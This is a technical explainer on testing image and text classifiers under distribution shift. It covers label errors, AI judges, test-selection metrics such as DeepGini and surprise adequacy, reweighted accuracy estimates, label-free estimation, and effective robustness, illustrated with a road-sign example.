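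Label errors matter most when the ID and OOD sets have different amounts of them. Suppose a classifier is truly 95% accurate on both sets, but 2% of the ID labels and 8% of the OOD labels are wrong. If its mistakes never match the wrong labels, it scores 93.1% on the ID set and 87.4% on the OOD set, so it appears to lose almost six points even though its true accuracy hasn't changed. Programmed corruptions such as fog are safer because each corrupted copy has the same label as its original, even when that label is wrong.

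Testers usually discover bad labels by looking at the model's failures, which biases the corrected score upward. Suppose a model scores 900 out of 1,000, but 20 of its 100 failures are correct answers with a bad label, and 10 of its 900 successes are wrong answers that match a bad label. Checking only the failures raises the score to 920, while checking everything gives 910. If checking everything is impractical, testers can check a random sample of the successes to estimate how many of them match a bad label.

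### AI models as labellers and judges

AI models that read both pictures and text can now do part of this work. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) examined pictures on which GPT-4o disagreed with their newly corrected ImageNet labels. Annotators reviewed these pictures again alongside several suggested labels, without knowing where each label came from. In about half of the cases, they adopted GPT-4o's label or added it to their own. GPT-4o was very useful for finding mistakes, but it was wrong too often to correct them alone. The researchers concluded that a model outperforms untrained online workers, and that trained people working with a model outperform both.

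How well a model does depends heavily on the task and on which model it is:

| Source | What the AI judged | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) | Whether an answer matches a known correct answer | 98.3%, kappa 0.97 |
| *OmniTaskonomy* (2026) | Which skill a question tests, by a vote of three models | People accepted 94.5% of labels |
| *VRIQ* (2026) | Whether a description of a puzzle is accurate | 92.8%, kappa 0.86 |
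| *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) | Properties of generated pictures, four judges compared | Kappa 0.47 to 0.81 |
| *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* | Whether a model answered as if nothing were wrong with the image | Kappa 0.63, or 0.47 without seeing the image |

The last row shows how a judge's errors can distort a failure count. The judge that saw the images found 96% of the failures people found, but people disagreed with about 40% of the failures it reported. People put the original model's failure rate at 39%, while this judge put it at 45% and the judge that read only the text put it at 74%. Both judges also rated a retrained version as worse than the original, though people had found it better.

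*VLTest* (2026) has a sensible way to check generated test inputs. It gives a judge the starting input, its known answers and the altered input, and the judge returns "preserved", "changed", "invalid" or "abstain". The judge does not receive the tested model's answer, so that answer cannot influence its verdict. A separate model call then decides whether the tested model's answer is correct, and VLTest never counts an abstention as confirmation of a failure.

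A judge from the same family as the tested model may share its mistakes, and those mistakes will go uncounted. In VRIQ, the judge came from the same family as the model that had drafted the reference descriptions, so the researchers added a judge from another company. Robustness testing has a further problem, because a test image is valid only if a person can label it, and the best models now match or beat people on some heavily distorted images. Such a model, used as a judge, may accept as valid a road sign that no driver could read.

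The developer therefore has to audit the judge on the task's own pictures. Suppose it accepts 900 of 1,000 foggy signs and rejects 100. A random sample of 100 would include only about ten rejections, so it is better to check 50 of each, as *Grounded or Guessing?* did with answers judged correct and incorrect. Suppose people agree with 48 of the 50 acceptances and 35 of the 50 rejections. Weighting each group by its share of the signs gives the judge an overall accuracy of $0.9\times96+0.1\times70=93.4\%$, whereas a plain average would give 83%. About 36 of the accepted signs are probably unreadable, and about 30 of the rejected ones are probably fine. With two people per sign, the audit needs 200 answers, while checking every sign would need 2,000.

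## Choosing which inputs to label

After a winter of test drives, the road-sign developer might have 10,000 unlabelled photographs and enough money to label 200 of them. Which 200 to label depends on what the labels are for. To find failures, the developer needs photographs that the classifier probably gets wrong. To estimate accuracy in winter, the developer needs a sample that resembles all 10,000. To retrain the classifier, the developer needs the photographs that would improve it most, which may be different from both. Researchers have proposed dozens of test selection metrics, which are scores for choosing which inputs to label first, and a metric that suits one of these aims can be useless or harmful for another.

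### What a random sample can tell

If a developer labels $n$ inputs at random and the model gets a share $a$ of them right, the margin of error is about

$$\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

With 200 labels and 90% right, the margin of error is 4.2 percentage points, so the true accuracy is probably between 86% and 94%. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. Labeling 200 photographs gives almost as precise an estimate for a pool of a million as for a pool of 10,000. The margin is wider for a difference between two samples, as in the comparison of German and Austrian signs.

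A random sample is also a slow way to find failures. At 90% accuracy the pool contains about 1,000 errors, and the 200 labels will reveal about 20 of them.

### Scores for ranking unlabelled inputs

Most of the scores fall into a few families.

**Uncertainty.** DeepGini uses the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$ that a network gives to the $K$ labels:

$$\text{DeepGini}(x)=1-\sum_{c=1}^{K}p_c(x)^2 .$$

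DeepGini gives a prediction split 50/50 between two labels a score of 0.5, and a 90/10 prediction a score of 0.18. The developer labels the inputs with the highest scores first. Other uncertainty scores use the top probability alone, the gap between the top two, or the entropy of all the probabilities. With two labels, all these scores rank the inputs in the same order. With more labels they can disagree. For example, DeepGini ranks a 50/25/25 prediction as riskier than a 50/50/0 one (0.625 against 0.5), while the gap between the top two reverses that order. All of these scores miss confident mistakes. If the network gives 99% to the wrong label for a photograph of a snow-covered sign, its DeepGini score is about 0.02, which puts it near the bottom of the labeling list.

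**Surprise.** These scores measure how unusual an input is compared with the training data, using the features inside the network. Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, define distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) as

$$\text{DSA}(x)=\frac{d_{\text{same}}(x)}{d_{\text{diff}}(x)+\varepsilon},$$

where $d_{\text{same}}$ is the distance to the nearest training example of the label the network predicted, $d_{\text{diff}}$ is the distance to the nearest example of any other label, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the network reads a sign as a 60 limit. If the nearest 60 sign in the training data is at distance 3 and the nearest other sign at distance 2, the DSA is 1.5. A value above 1 means that the closest training example has a different label from the one the network chose. A likelihood-based version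 (LSA) instead estimates how rare the input's features are among training examples of the predicted label. Both need the training data, so a team that bought its model usually cannot compute them.

**Diversity** methods select a varied group of inputs rather than scoring each input separately. Geometric diversity and standard deviation measure the spread of features from a separate, pretrained network, and neuron coverage can also be used to measure diversity. *Adaptive test selection for deep neural networks* (2022) selects inputs for which the tested model's own outputs differ from one another.

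Cross-entropy sampling and PACE both choose a small set of inputs that represents the whole pool, aiming to estimate accuracy more precisely than a random sample of the same size would. Cross-entropy sampling picks a set whose features have nearly the same distribution as the pool's, while PACE sorts the pool into clusters and takes representatives from each.

Some methods combine families. DAT (distribution-aware test selection), from *An Empirical Study on Data Distribution-Aware Test Selection for Deep Learning Enhancement* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2022), uses a detector to split the pool into ID and OOD inputs. It selects the most uncertain ID inputs, because the network should handle this kind of data well but has evidently not learned these examples. It selects a representative sample of the OOD inputs, because the network's uncertainty is unreliable on kinds of data it has never seen.

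### Correcting a sample that favours failures

Suppose the network is confident about 8,000 of the 10,000 winter photographs and uncertain about the other 2,000. The developer labels 100 from each group at random and finds that the network got 98 of the confident ones and 60 of the uncertain ones right. The plain average is 158 out of 200, or 79%, which is too low because uncertain photographs are overrepresented. Weighting each group by its share of the pool, as with the risky signs photographed with the newer camera, gives

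$$0.8\times98\%+0.2\times60\%=90.4\%.$$

The reweighted estimate is also more precise than one from a random sample. Its margin of error is about 2.9 points, compared with 4.1 for 200 random labels at the same accuracy. A random sample would need about 390 labels to match it. The developer has also found 42 failures, while a random sample of 200 would contain about 19.

The same correction works if every input has its own chance $\pi_i$ of selection. Write $y_i=1$ if the model fails on input $i$ and 0 otherwise. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the failure rate in a pool of $N$ inputs, from a sample $S$, is

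$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i\in S}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

In the example, each confident photograph had a 1 in 80 chance of selection, so each failure among them stands for 80 in the pool. Each failure among the uncertain photographs stands for 20. The total is $2\times80+40\times20=960$ failures, or 9.6% of the pool, as before.

The correction requires every input to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. Labelling only the 200 photographs with the highest DeepGini scores fails this condition, because the other 9,800 had no chance of selection and reweighting cannot recover their results. Very small chances also cause problems. If a photograph with a 1 in 2,000 chance of selection enters the sample and the network fails on it, it counts as 2,000 failures and moves the estimate by 20 percentage points.

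Several methods are designed to find failures and estimate accuracy with the same labels. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) introduced one called DeepEST, which keeps adjusting its sampling to favour inputs likely to fail, then corrects the accuracy estimate for this bias. *DeepSample* (2024) added five more techniques based on probability sampling.

Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella tested how well such corrections work on 17 models that classify program code, for instance as vulnerable or safe. They drew 200 test items with each of 12 sampling strategies, guided by each of seven scores, and repeated every draw 30 times. Random sampling was typically off by 2.5 to 3.4 points, depending on the task. DeepEST was off by about 5 to 10 points, and pivotal sampling, which also selects items with unequal chances, by 12 to 33.

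Only two methods reliably beat random sampling, and both resemble the worked example. They divide the pool into groups by score, draw at random within each group, and weight the results. Their typical error was about 2 to 3.5 points, so the gain was modest. They also found no more failures than random sampling did. In 200 labels on the task of spotting duplicated code, random sampling found about 41 failures, the better of the two methods found at most about 42, and the best failure-seeking strategy found 97. The worked example has lower error and finds more failures because it takes half its labels from the risky fifth of the pool.

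For most developers, it is enough to divide the inputs into two to five groups by the model's confidence, with extra labels for the uncertain groups and at least about 50 for the confident ones. The confident groups need this minimum because confidence scores cannot predict the failures there, and each of those failures has a large weight in the estimate.

### The 2026 comparison of 15 metrics

In the broadest comparison so far, Zhang and colleagues tested 15 selection metrics on 13 networks that classify handwritten digits, film reviews and Android apps, or predict steering angles. They used ordinary test data and five kinds of shift: corruptions, adversarial attacks, later time periods, data from other collections, and changed label frequencies. They tried four budgets of 50 to 200 labels, for a total of 1,640 combinations of metric, budget and setting.

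For each combination they counted the errors among the chosen inputs, compared the accuracy on those inputs with the accuracy on the whole pool, and measured how much retraining on them helped. The table shows the first two results for classification tasks, averaged over 22 settings. The average budget was 125 labels. The failure counts for random choice, geometric diversity and DeepEST come from adding up the results for individual settings.

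| How the metric chooses | Failures among 125 labels | Average error in estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 16 | 2.0 points |
| Geometric diversity | 16 | 2.2 points |
| DeepEST | about 43 | 22.7 points |
| DeepGini | 59 | 35.9 points |
| Distance-based surprise | 105 | 73.1 points |

A metric that is better at finding failures gives a worse estimate of accuracy, almost entirely because the inputs it chooses contain a larger share of errors than the pool does. About 84% of the inputs chosen by DSA were errors, compared with about 12% of the pool, and the difference is roughly the 73 points in the table.

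Random choice also gave better estimates than all four methods designed for estimation: cross-entropy sampling, PACE, DeepEST and DeepReduce, which combines coverage with matching the pool. The comparison is unfair to DeepEST because its error in the table is that of a plain average of the chosen inputs, without the reweighting central to the method. Asgari and colleagues did reweight, and DeepEST still did worse than random sampling.

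The rankings barely changed with the type of shift or the budget. One exception was label shift, where cross-entropy sampling estimated accuracy best, with an average error of 1.1 points compared with 1.6 for random selection. On the steering networks, where DeepGini and DSA do not apply, selecting by neuron coverage found the most errors, about 66 compared with 38 for random selection.

A high failure count can come from one fault found many times. Zhang and colleagues therefore grouped the errors by their features and treated each group as a separate fault. To check this, they retrained networks on part of one group. Accuracy rose by an average of 67 to 87 points on the rest of that group, depending on the dataset, but by only 16 to 32 on other groups. DSA still did best overall when they counted groups, finding about ten. But on film reviews, for one network, a developer who wants to know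 what goes wrong would learn more from DAT, which found 35 errors in seven or eight groups, than from DSA, which found 123 errors in only two.

The study has limits that matter for natural robustness. Its networks are small and mostly old, ranging from about 7,000 to about 19 million weights. Every shifted pool was half ID and half OOD data, so the finding that the type of shift hardly matters applies to that mixture. A pool of winter photographs may be entirely OOD. Hu and colleagues varied the share of OOD data from 0% to 100% and found that the best metric depended on it, at least for retraining.

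### Does surprise really find the most failures?

The DSA result is the least reliable part of the comparison. On film reviews, which have two possible labels, 123 of the 125 inputs it chose were errors for a network with 87% accuracy. With two labels, reversing a wrong answer makes it right, so the developer could have fixed nearly all of those errors without any labels. DeepGini's choices for the same network were wrong 55% of the time, about what one would expect when a network gives two labels nearly equal probability. A score computed without the true labels should rarely pick errors 98% of the time. The true labels may have entered the calculation, for example if the program measured the distance to the input's true class instead of its predicted class, but that is a guess.

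Other studies have not reproduced the result. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, compared 23 methods on six image and text datasets. They ranked all the test inputs and measured how early the errors appeared, on a scale where a random order scores about 50%. DeepGini scored between 77% and 91% on ordinary data, and the surprise scores, including DSA, ranged from 49% to 61%. Part of the conflict arises because Li and colleagues ordered inputs to cover many levels of surprise instead of taking the most surprising first, which puts many unsurprising inputs near the top. On code, Asgari and colleagues found that surprise did at least as well as uncertainty for duplicated code but clearly worse for vulnerabilities.

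Li and colleagues' own method, DuFP, combines both ideas. One part of its score measures how close an input lies to a competing label, and the other measures how poorly the training examples of the predicted label support the prediction. DuFP came first in 14 of 18 tests and second in the rest. But on corrupted data it led DeepGini by only 0.6 to 2.4 points, and most of its larger gains came from adversarial inputs. DuFP took between 11 seconds and 19 minutes, while DeepGini took under a tenth of a second.

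If a share $m$ of the inputs are errors, even a perfect order scores only $1-m/2$, which is 95% when a tenth are errors and 75% when half are. Scores fall on badly corrupted data partly because this maximum is lower, so a reviewer should not compare them across datasets.

Given this evidence, DeepGini or another simple uncertainty score is a sensible default for finding failures. A developer who has the training data can compare DSA with it on a few thousand old labeled inputs, which takes only computing time.

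### When to stop looking for failures

As a developer labels inputs down a ranked list, failures become rarer, until another label is no longer worth its price. *AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stopping rule. If a label costs $c$ and finding a failure is worth $v$, labelling should stop when the estimated rate of new failures falls below $c/v$. With labels at 50 cents and failures worth €5 each, the developer stops when fewer than one in ten new labels reveals a failure. In the paper's experiments, labelling until this point revealed 65% to 84% of the failures and used 9% to 31% of the labelling budget.

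The hard part is deciding how much a failure matters, since a missed stop sign is more serious than a misread parking sign. Stopping also doesn't show that the model handles the rest of the list correctly. The ranking puts confident mistakes at the bottom, so the developer should keep some labels for a random sample of the inputs it would skip.

### Choosing data for retraining

For retraining, random choice is hard to beat. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, labeling random inputs raised accuracy on the remaining pool by an average of 4.04 points over all 30 settings. Likelihood-based surprise, the best metric that applied to every setting, raised it by 4.46 points, but more than half of that average came from two pools of adversarial inputs. DSA, which was best at finding failures, slightly lowered accuracy on average. The rankings also changed a lot with the labeling budget. For example,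 standard deviation ranked last with 50 labels and first with 200.

Hu and colleagues retrained 71,280 networks with six earlier metrics and found that random choice worked best once more than 70% of the new data were OOD. They therefore designed DAT, and report accuracy gains up to 30% larger than those of the other metrics on natural shifts. On the classification tasks in the 2026 comparison, DAT gained 4.0 points, while the best metric gained 4.4.

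Developers also have to decide whether to retrain on the new inputs alone or together with the original training data. Hu and colleagues recommend using both. Zhang and colleagues found that the better choice depends on the data. For Android apps, the new inputs alone did about one point better. For steering, including the original data did two points better on average, but only because of the pool of adversarial inputs. On the other seven pools, the new inputs alone did about half a point better. It is easy to try both options and compare them on a validation set.

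### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods estimate accuracy on OOD data with no new labels at all. The simplest good one, average thresholded confidence (ATC), needs only a labelled ID set:

1. Measure the network's accuracy on the ID set, say 95%.
2. Find the confidence level that 95% of the ID inputs exceed, say 0.62.
3. Count the share of the new inputs that exceed 0.62. If it is 80%, the predicted accuracy is 80%.

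Another method estimates accuracy without labels by measuring how often several models trained for the same task agree. Two models that are often right will often agree, and across many models, agreement on new data tends to follow the same pattern as accuracy.

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they measured the correlation between a method's ranking of the models and the correct ranking, where 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation and −1 is a reversed ranking. They counted a method as effective above 0.7.

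| Test data | ATC | Agreement | Effective methods, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with programmed corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-C, highest severity | 0.93 | 0.93 | 4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.74 | 0.93 | 4 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Lymph-node images from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays, worst group of patients | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

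Yu and colleagues conclude that the methods work on programmed corruptions and generally fail on natural shifts. The two best methods did well on several natural shifts, including ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R, but failed on data from new cameras, hospitals and patient groups, where a developer most needs a warning. A method can rank 100 models correctly and still overstate the accuracy of every one by ten points, so even a perfect ranking would not be enough for a team with one model.

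Confident mistakes explain some of these failures. In one dataset, most blond people in the training photographs are women. The networks tend to classify blond men as not blond with high confidence, and ATC counts those answers as correct.

Newer methods use more information. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) uses the network's raw scores, because converting them to probabilities loses some information. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that distribution shift distorts the tested model's outputs, making any method that relies only on them unreliable, so it adds a large general-purpose model as a second source of evidence. This should help when the two models make different mistakes.

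*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) points out that every label-free method must rely on assumptions. For example, none can detect concept shift when the inputs look the same as before. A label-free estimate is therefore useful as an alarm or for deciding which of 20 sites to label first, but it should not be the basis for passing a model.

Prediction-powered inference uses a few labels to correct such an estimate. Suppose the network's average confidence over the 10,000 winter photographs is 94%. On 200 of them, chosen at random and labelled, its average confidence is 94.5% and its accuracy is 90%. Subtracting this 4.5-point overconfidence from 94% gives a corrected estimate of 89.5%. The margin of error depends on how closely confidence matches correctness on each photograph. If the network's confidence is low whenever it is wrong, the margin is much smaller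 than with the 200 labels alone. If its confidence is high when it misreads snow-covered signs, the estimate is still unbiased, but the 9,800 unlabelled photographs barely reduce the margin.

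## Scoring a model across distributions

After labelling, the tester has a list of right and wrong answers for each distribution. The first scores to compute are accuracy on each distribution, the gap from in-distribution (ID) accuracy, accuracy on the worst group, and how often answers change between paired inputs. A developer comparing training methods may also want effective robustness, which requires results from many models.

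### Accuracy with an interval

The usual margin of error fails for near-perfect scores. For a classifier that gets all of 100 signs right, the formula gives a margin of zero, although the classifier could still make mistakes on other signs. Taori and colleagues report Clopper–Pearson intervals instead, as does *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021). The 95% interval excludes any true accuracy for which the chance of scoring at least as high as observed, or the chance of scoring at least as low, is below 2.5%. For 100 out of 100, the interval starts at 96.4%, because a classifier with that accuracy gets all 100 signs right 2.5% of the time. Like the usual margin, this interval assumes independent inputs.

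If 95% of apps are harmless, a malware detector that approves everything is 95% accurate. Distribution shifts often change the class balance, so *Data Curation Matters* (2025) also compares models by macro-F1.

### The gap from ID accuracy

The gap is ID accuracy minus accuracy on a shifted set. Both accuracies have sampling error, so the gap does too. If a classifier gets 95% of 250 ID signs and 82% of 250 snowy signs right, the gap is 13 points, with a margin of about 5.5 points either way.

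The gap between a model's accuracy on the original data and on the shifted data doesn't show how accurate the model is on either. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The first has a much smaller gap, but the second is still slightly more accurate on the shifted data. A developer choosing between them for those conditions should pick the second, so a report should always give both accuracies alongside the gap.

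### The worst group

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the groups the tester has defined, such as regions, hospitals or types of sign. Miller and colleagues score each satellite-image model by its accuracy in the region of the world where it does worst, so good results in other regions can't make up for poor results there.

The lowest of several noisy scores tends to be below that group's true accuracy. Suppose a classifier is truly 90% accurate on each of ten sign types, and the tester labels 100 signs of each. Each score will vary by about three points by chance, and the lowest of the ten will average about 85%, so the apparent five-point weakness is due to chance. To avoid this error, the tester can use half the labels to find the worst group and the other half to measure its accuracy. The report should also name the group and give its size, since two models with the same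 worst-group score may fail on different groups.

Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups that someone recorded. If a model does poorly on signs partly covered by branches, but no one noted which signs were covered, its accuracy may look fine on every recorded group.

### Answers that flip between paired inputs

A foggy copy and its clear original form a pair, and so do two cameras' pictures of one sign. Wei and colleagues sort such pairs into five outcomes. The table applies their scheme to two invented classifiers, each tested on 1,000 clear photographs and their foggy copies:

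| Clear photograph, then foggy copy | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 870 | 900 |
| Right, then wrong | 80 | 50 |
| Wrong, then right | 30 | 0 |
| Wrong both times, same answer | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong both times, different answers | 10 | 0 |

Both classifiers are 95% accurate on clear photographs and 90% accurate in fog. But A changes its answer between the two conditions on 12% of the signs, and B on only 5%. A is less stable, which matters in a car that sees the same sign in many frames as the fog thickens and thins.

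The drop in accuracy equals the share of newly wrong answers minus the share of newly right ones. Its margin of error depends on how many answers changed between right and wrong. The margin is about 2.0 points for A and 1.4 for B, while two unrelated samples of 1,000 would give a margin of 2.3 points.

The flip rate alone is easy to misread, because it counts corrected answers as flips and ignores answers that stay wrong. Wei and colleagues also describe a change that neither accuracy nor the flip rate shows. If a car acts only on answers above a confidence threshold, fog may push the confidence of a correct answer below that threshold, and the car then ignores the sign.

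Taori and colleagues use a stricter score for video. A model gets credit for a frame only if it is also right on every similar-looking frame up to ten before or after it. This score is closer to a worst case than an average, so it should not go in the same column as ordinary accuracy.

### Why mixed test sets mislead

Some studies pour ID and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs into one test set and report one accuracy. If a share $w$ of the inputs is OOD, that number is

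$$\text{acc}_{\text{mix}}=(1-w)\,\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}+w\,\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}} .$$

The malware classifier tested by Zhang and colleagues scores 99.23% on ID apps and 84.48% on a half-and-half mix of ID apps and apps from another collection. If the ID half scores as before, the score on the other collection is $2\times84.48-99.23=69.73\%$. The loss there is almost 30 points, twice the drop on the mix.

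Estimating OOD accuracy from a mixed score is useful for published results but a poor way to run a new test. With a half-and-half mix, any error in the mixed score doubles in the OOD estimate, and with 10% OOD data it grows tenfold. The estimate also assumes that the ID half of the mix scores the same as the full ID set, which can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues' film-review model scores 87.57% on ID reviews and 42.89% on a mix with adversarial ones, so its estimated accuracy on the adversarial reviews would be −1.8%. Since accuracy can't be negative, the ID half must have scored lower than the full ID set or made up less than half of the mix.

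The mix of ID and OOD data can change which model scores higher. Suppose one model scores 99% on ID data and 70% on OOD data, and another scores 97% and 74%. On an even mix, the second model scores higher, 85.5% to 84.5%. If only a tenth of the data is OOD, the first scores higher, 96.1% to 94.7%. The tester should therefore score each distribution separately.

### Effective robustness

Suppose a new training method raises accuracy on night photographs from 66% to 70% and also raises ID accuracy. Models with higher ID accuracy usually do better on shifted data too, so the gain at night may be no larger than expected from the ID gain. Taori and colleagues proposed effective robustness to measure accuracy on shifted data beyond the level expected at a given ID accuracy.

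The method needs a set of baseline models that nobody trained specially for robustness. The tester measures each one on the ID set and on the shifted set, and fits a line that predicts the second accuracy from the first. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a straight line through raw percentages fits badly. The logit, $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. If $w$ is the slope and $b$ the intercept, the expected accuracy on the shifted set is

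$$\beta(x)=\operatorname{logit}^{-1}\big(w\operatorname{logit}(x)+b\big),$$

and effective robustness is the model's actual OOD accuracy minus $\beta$ of its ID accuracy.

With a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.7, an ID accuracy of 80% has a logit of 1.386. Subtracting 0.7 gives 0.686, which converts back to an expected accuracy of 66.5% under the shift. A model that actually scores 70% has an effective robustness of 3.5 points. On this line, the shift roughly halves the odds of a right answer. For a model at 80%, the odds fall from 4:1 to about 2:1, an expected loss of 13.5 points. For a model at 95%, they fall from 19:1 to about 9.4:1, or 90.4% accuracy, an expected loss of under 5 points.

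Measured against the same line, the model that fell from 80% to 75% is 8.5 points above its expected accuracy, and the one that fell from 90% to 76% is 5.7 points below.

A training method can raise a model's effective robustness while lowering its accuracy on both ID and OOD data. Suppose a method lowers ID accuracy from 80% to 70% and night accuracy from 66.5% to 60%. The line predicts 53.7% night accuracy for a model with 70% ID accuracy, so the method gains 6.3 points of effective robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore also compute relative robustness, the OOD accuracy with the method minus the OOD accuracy without it, which here is −6.5 points. In their tests on one video dataset, models trained against adversarial attacks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but the ResNet-50 networks among them averaged −8.5 points of relative robustness.

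Most developers have only one model, so they have no line to compare it with. They can make baselines with little compute by training on a fraction of the data, stopping early or changing the network's size. Miller and colleagues found that these changes usually move a model along the line rather than off it. A dozen such models, spread over a wide range of ID accuracy, give a rough line. If they do not fall near a line, effective robustness has no meaning for that shift, and the tester should leave it out.

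Some papers define effective robustness differently. Ponnock uses OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy, and notes that this differs from the usual definition. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. For example, a model with 80% ID and 70% OOD accuracy has a ratio of 0.875, and one with 95% and 85% has a ratio of 0.895, but the first is 3.5 points above the line given earlier and the second is 5.4 points below it. In Ponnock's experiments, robustness rose with longer training when measured by the ratio but fell when measured by distance from the line. Reviewers can tell which definition a paper uses by first checking whether it fits a line.

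### The studies that established the trend

Taori and colleagues fitted their lines to 78 ordinary ImageNet classifiers and then compared the rest of their 204 models with those lines. ID accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNet-V2 almost perfectly and accuracy on ObjectNet nearly as well. Most of the 86 models with some deliberate robustness intervention were close to the line on collected photographs. Only training on much more data helped on several natural shifts, though not reliably. The best such model reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNet-V2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, while another, trained on 300 million images, was 0.23 points below the line.

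They also found that effective robustness on edited images was a poor predictor of effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. Across the models, the correlation was 0.24 for programmed corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. Single corruptions such as brightness and blur predicted a little better, but training on them did not produce models with much effective robustness on collected datasets. Comparing raw accuracies would have hidden how weak these relationships are, because better models generally score higher on every dataset. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) also removes the effect of ID performance when it tests whether language models' results on two OOD sets agree.

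ImageNet-A does not follow the pattern because its creators used a ResNet-50 to select hard photographs, so models less accurate than ResNet-50 score near chance on it. Above that level, each extra point of ImageNet accuracy comes with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A, so a single line fitted to both groups of models would be meaningless.

Miller and colleagues trained or collected more than 3,000 models to see how widely the trend holds. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, after a transformation very similar to the logit:

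| Training data | Shifted data | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | Programmed fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite pictures | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

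A simple theory can explain why models' accuracies on the original and shifted data should fall along a line. Suppose the two classes are round clouds of points in a high-dimensional space, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with spread $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has accuracy $\Phi(m)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $m=\theta\cdot\mu/(\sigma\|\theta\|)$. Suppose the shift multiplies the centres by $\alpha$ and the spread by $\gamma$, then moves the centres in a random direction. The move hardly matters, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to $\theta$. The new accuracy is about $\Phi(\tfrac{\alpha}{\gamma}m)$, so applying the inverse of $\Phi$ to both accuracies gives a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. With a slope of 0.7, a model at 95% has $m=1.645$ and falls to about 87.5%.

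The derivation also suggests that models may not fall on the line if the shift changes the shape of the clouds, or if its direction is related to what the models have learned. Synthetic Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 changes the shape, and $R^2$ with this noise was only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the images, $R^2$ rose to 0.93.

### Where the trend weakens or reverses

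Miller and colleagues' clearest exception was the lymph-node dataset from Dutch hospitals. Models with about 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital, and averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the spread. For a shift like this, a good ID score is no evidence of accuracy at the new hospital, and a single training run is weak evidence of how the next run will score.

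Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found a reversed trend in the same data. They took ten networks that differed only in their random starting point, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer for one to ten passes through the data. Among models built on the same network, more passes generally raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. The pattern vanished when they plotted only the ten-pass models from all ten networks, which may be why an earlier large study had missed it. They also found reversed trends of varying strength in four of five other datasets.

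A developer who stops training at the highest ID accuracy may therefore discard the version that works best on other distributions. Choosing the version with the best score on the OOD test set would make that set unreliable for the final evaluation, so the developer needs a separate OOD validation set, such as data from a hospital that is in neither the training data nor the final test.

Wrong labels in the training data can cause a reversal too. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained over 400 networks on satellite images in which the region partly predicted the label. With clean labels, ID and OOD accuracy rose together. When they added label noise with a probability of 0.5 and let the networks memorise it completely, the models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. Networks whose training stopped before they had memorised everything showed a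 weaker version of the normal trend. They argue that memorising a wrong label means relying on irrelevant details of the image, which change under the shift. In their simulations, a larger dataset made this worse because it contained more wrong labels to memorise. Most datasets contain far less noise, so the experiment shows that the reversal can happen but gives little idea of how often it does.

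A trend that holds for a whole test set may still fail for a large part of it. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents OODSelect, a program that searches an OOD set for inputs on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. On chest X-rays from a hospital system left out of training, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 over the full set but −0.60 on a subset the program found, which contained 55,000 of the 71,433 X-rays (about three quarters). Models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining and on those with an enlarged central chest area. In a set of objects drawn in different styles, the correlation clearly reversed on only about 6% of the pictures.

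A search for a reversed correlation will tend to find one, so the result needs checking. Salaudeen and colleagues found the subsets with some models and tested them on others. Random subsets of the same size kept the positive correlation, and the most often misclassified inputs showed almost no correlation, so the subsets are not just collections of hard or mislabelled images. Most teams cannot run thousands of models, but a developer with ten versions of a model can still compare the best and worst by ID accuracy and look at the OOD inputs that only the worse one gets right. If those inputs have something in common, they form a new group to test.

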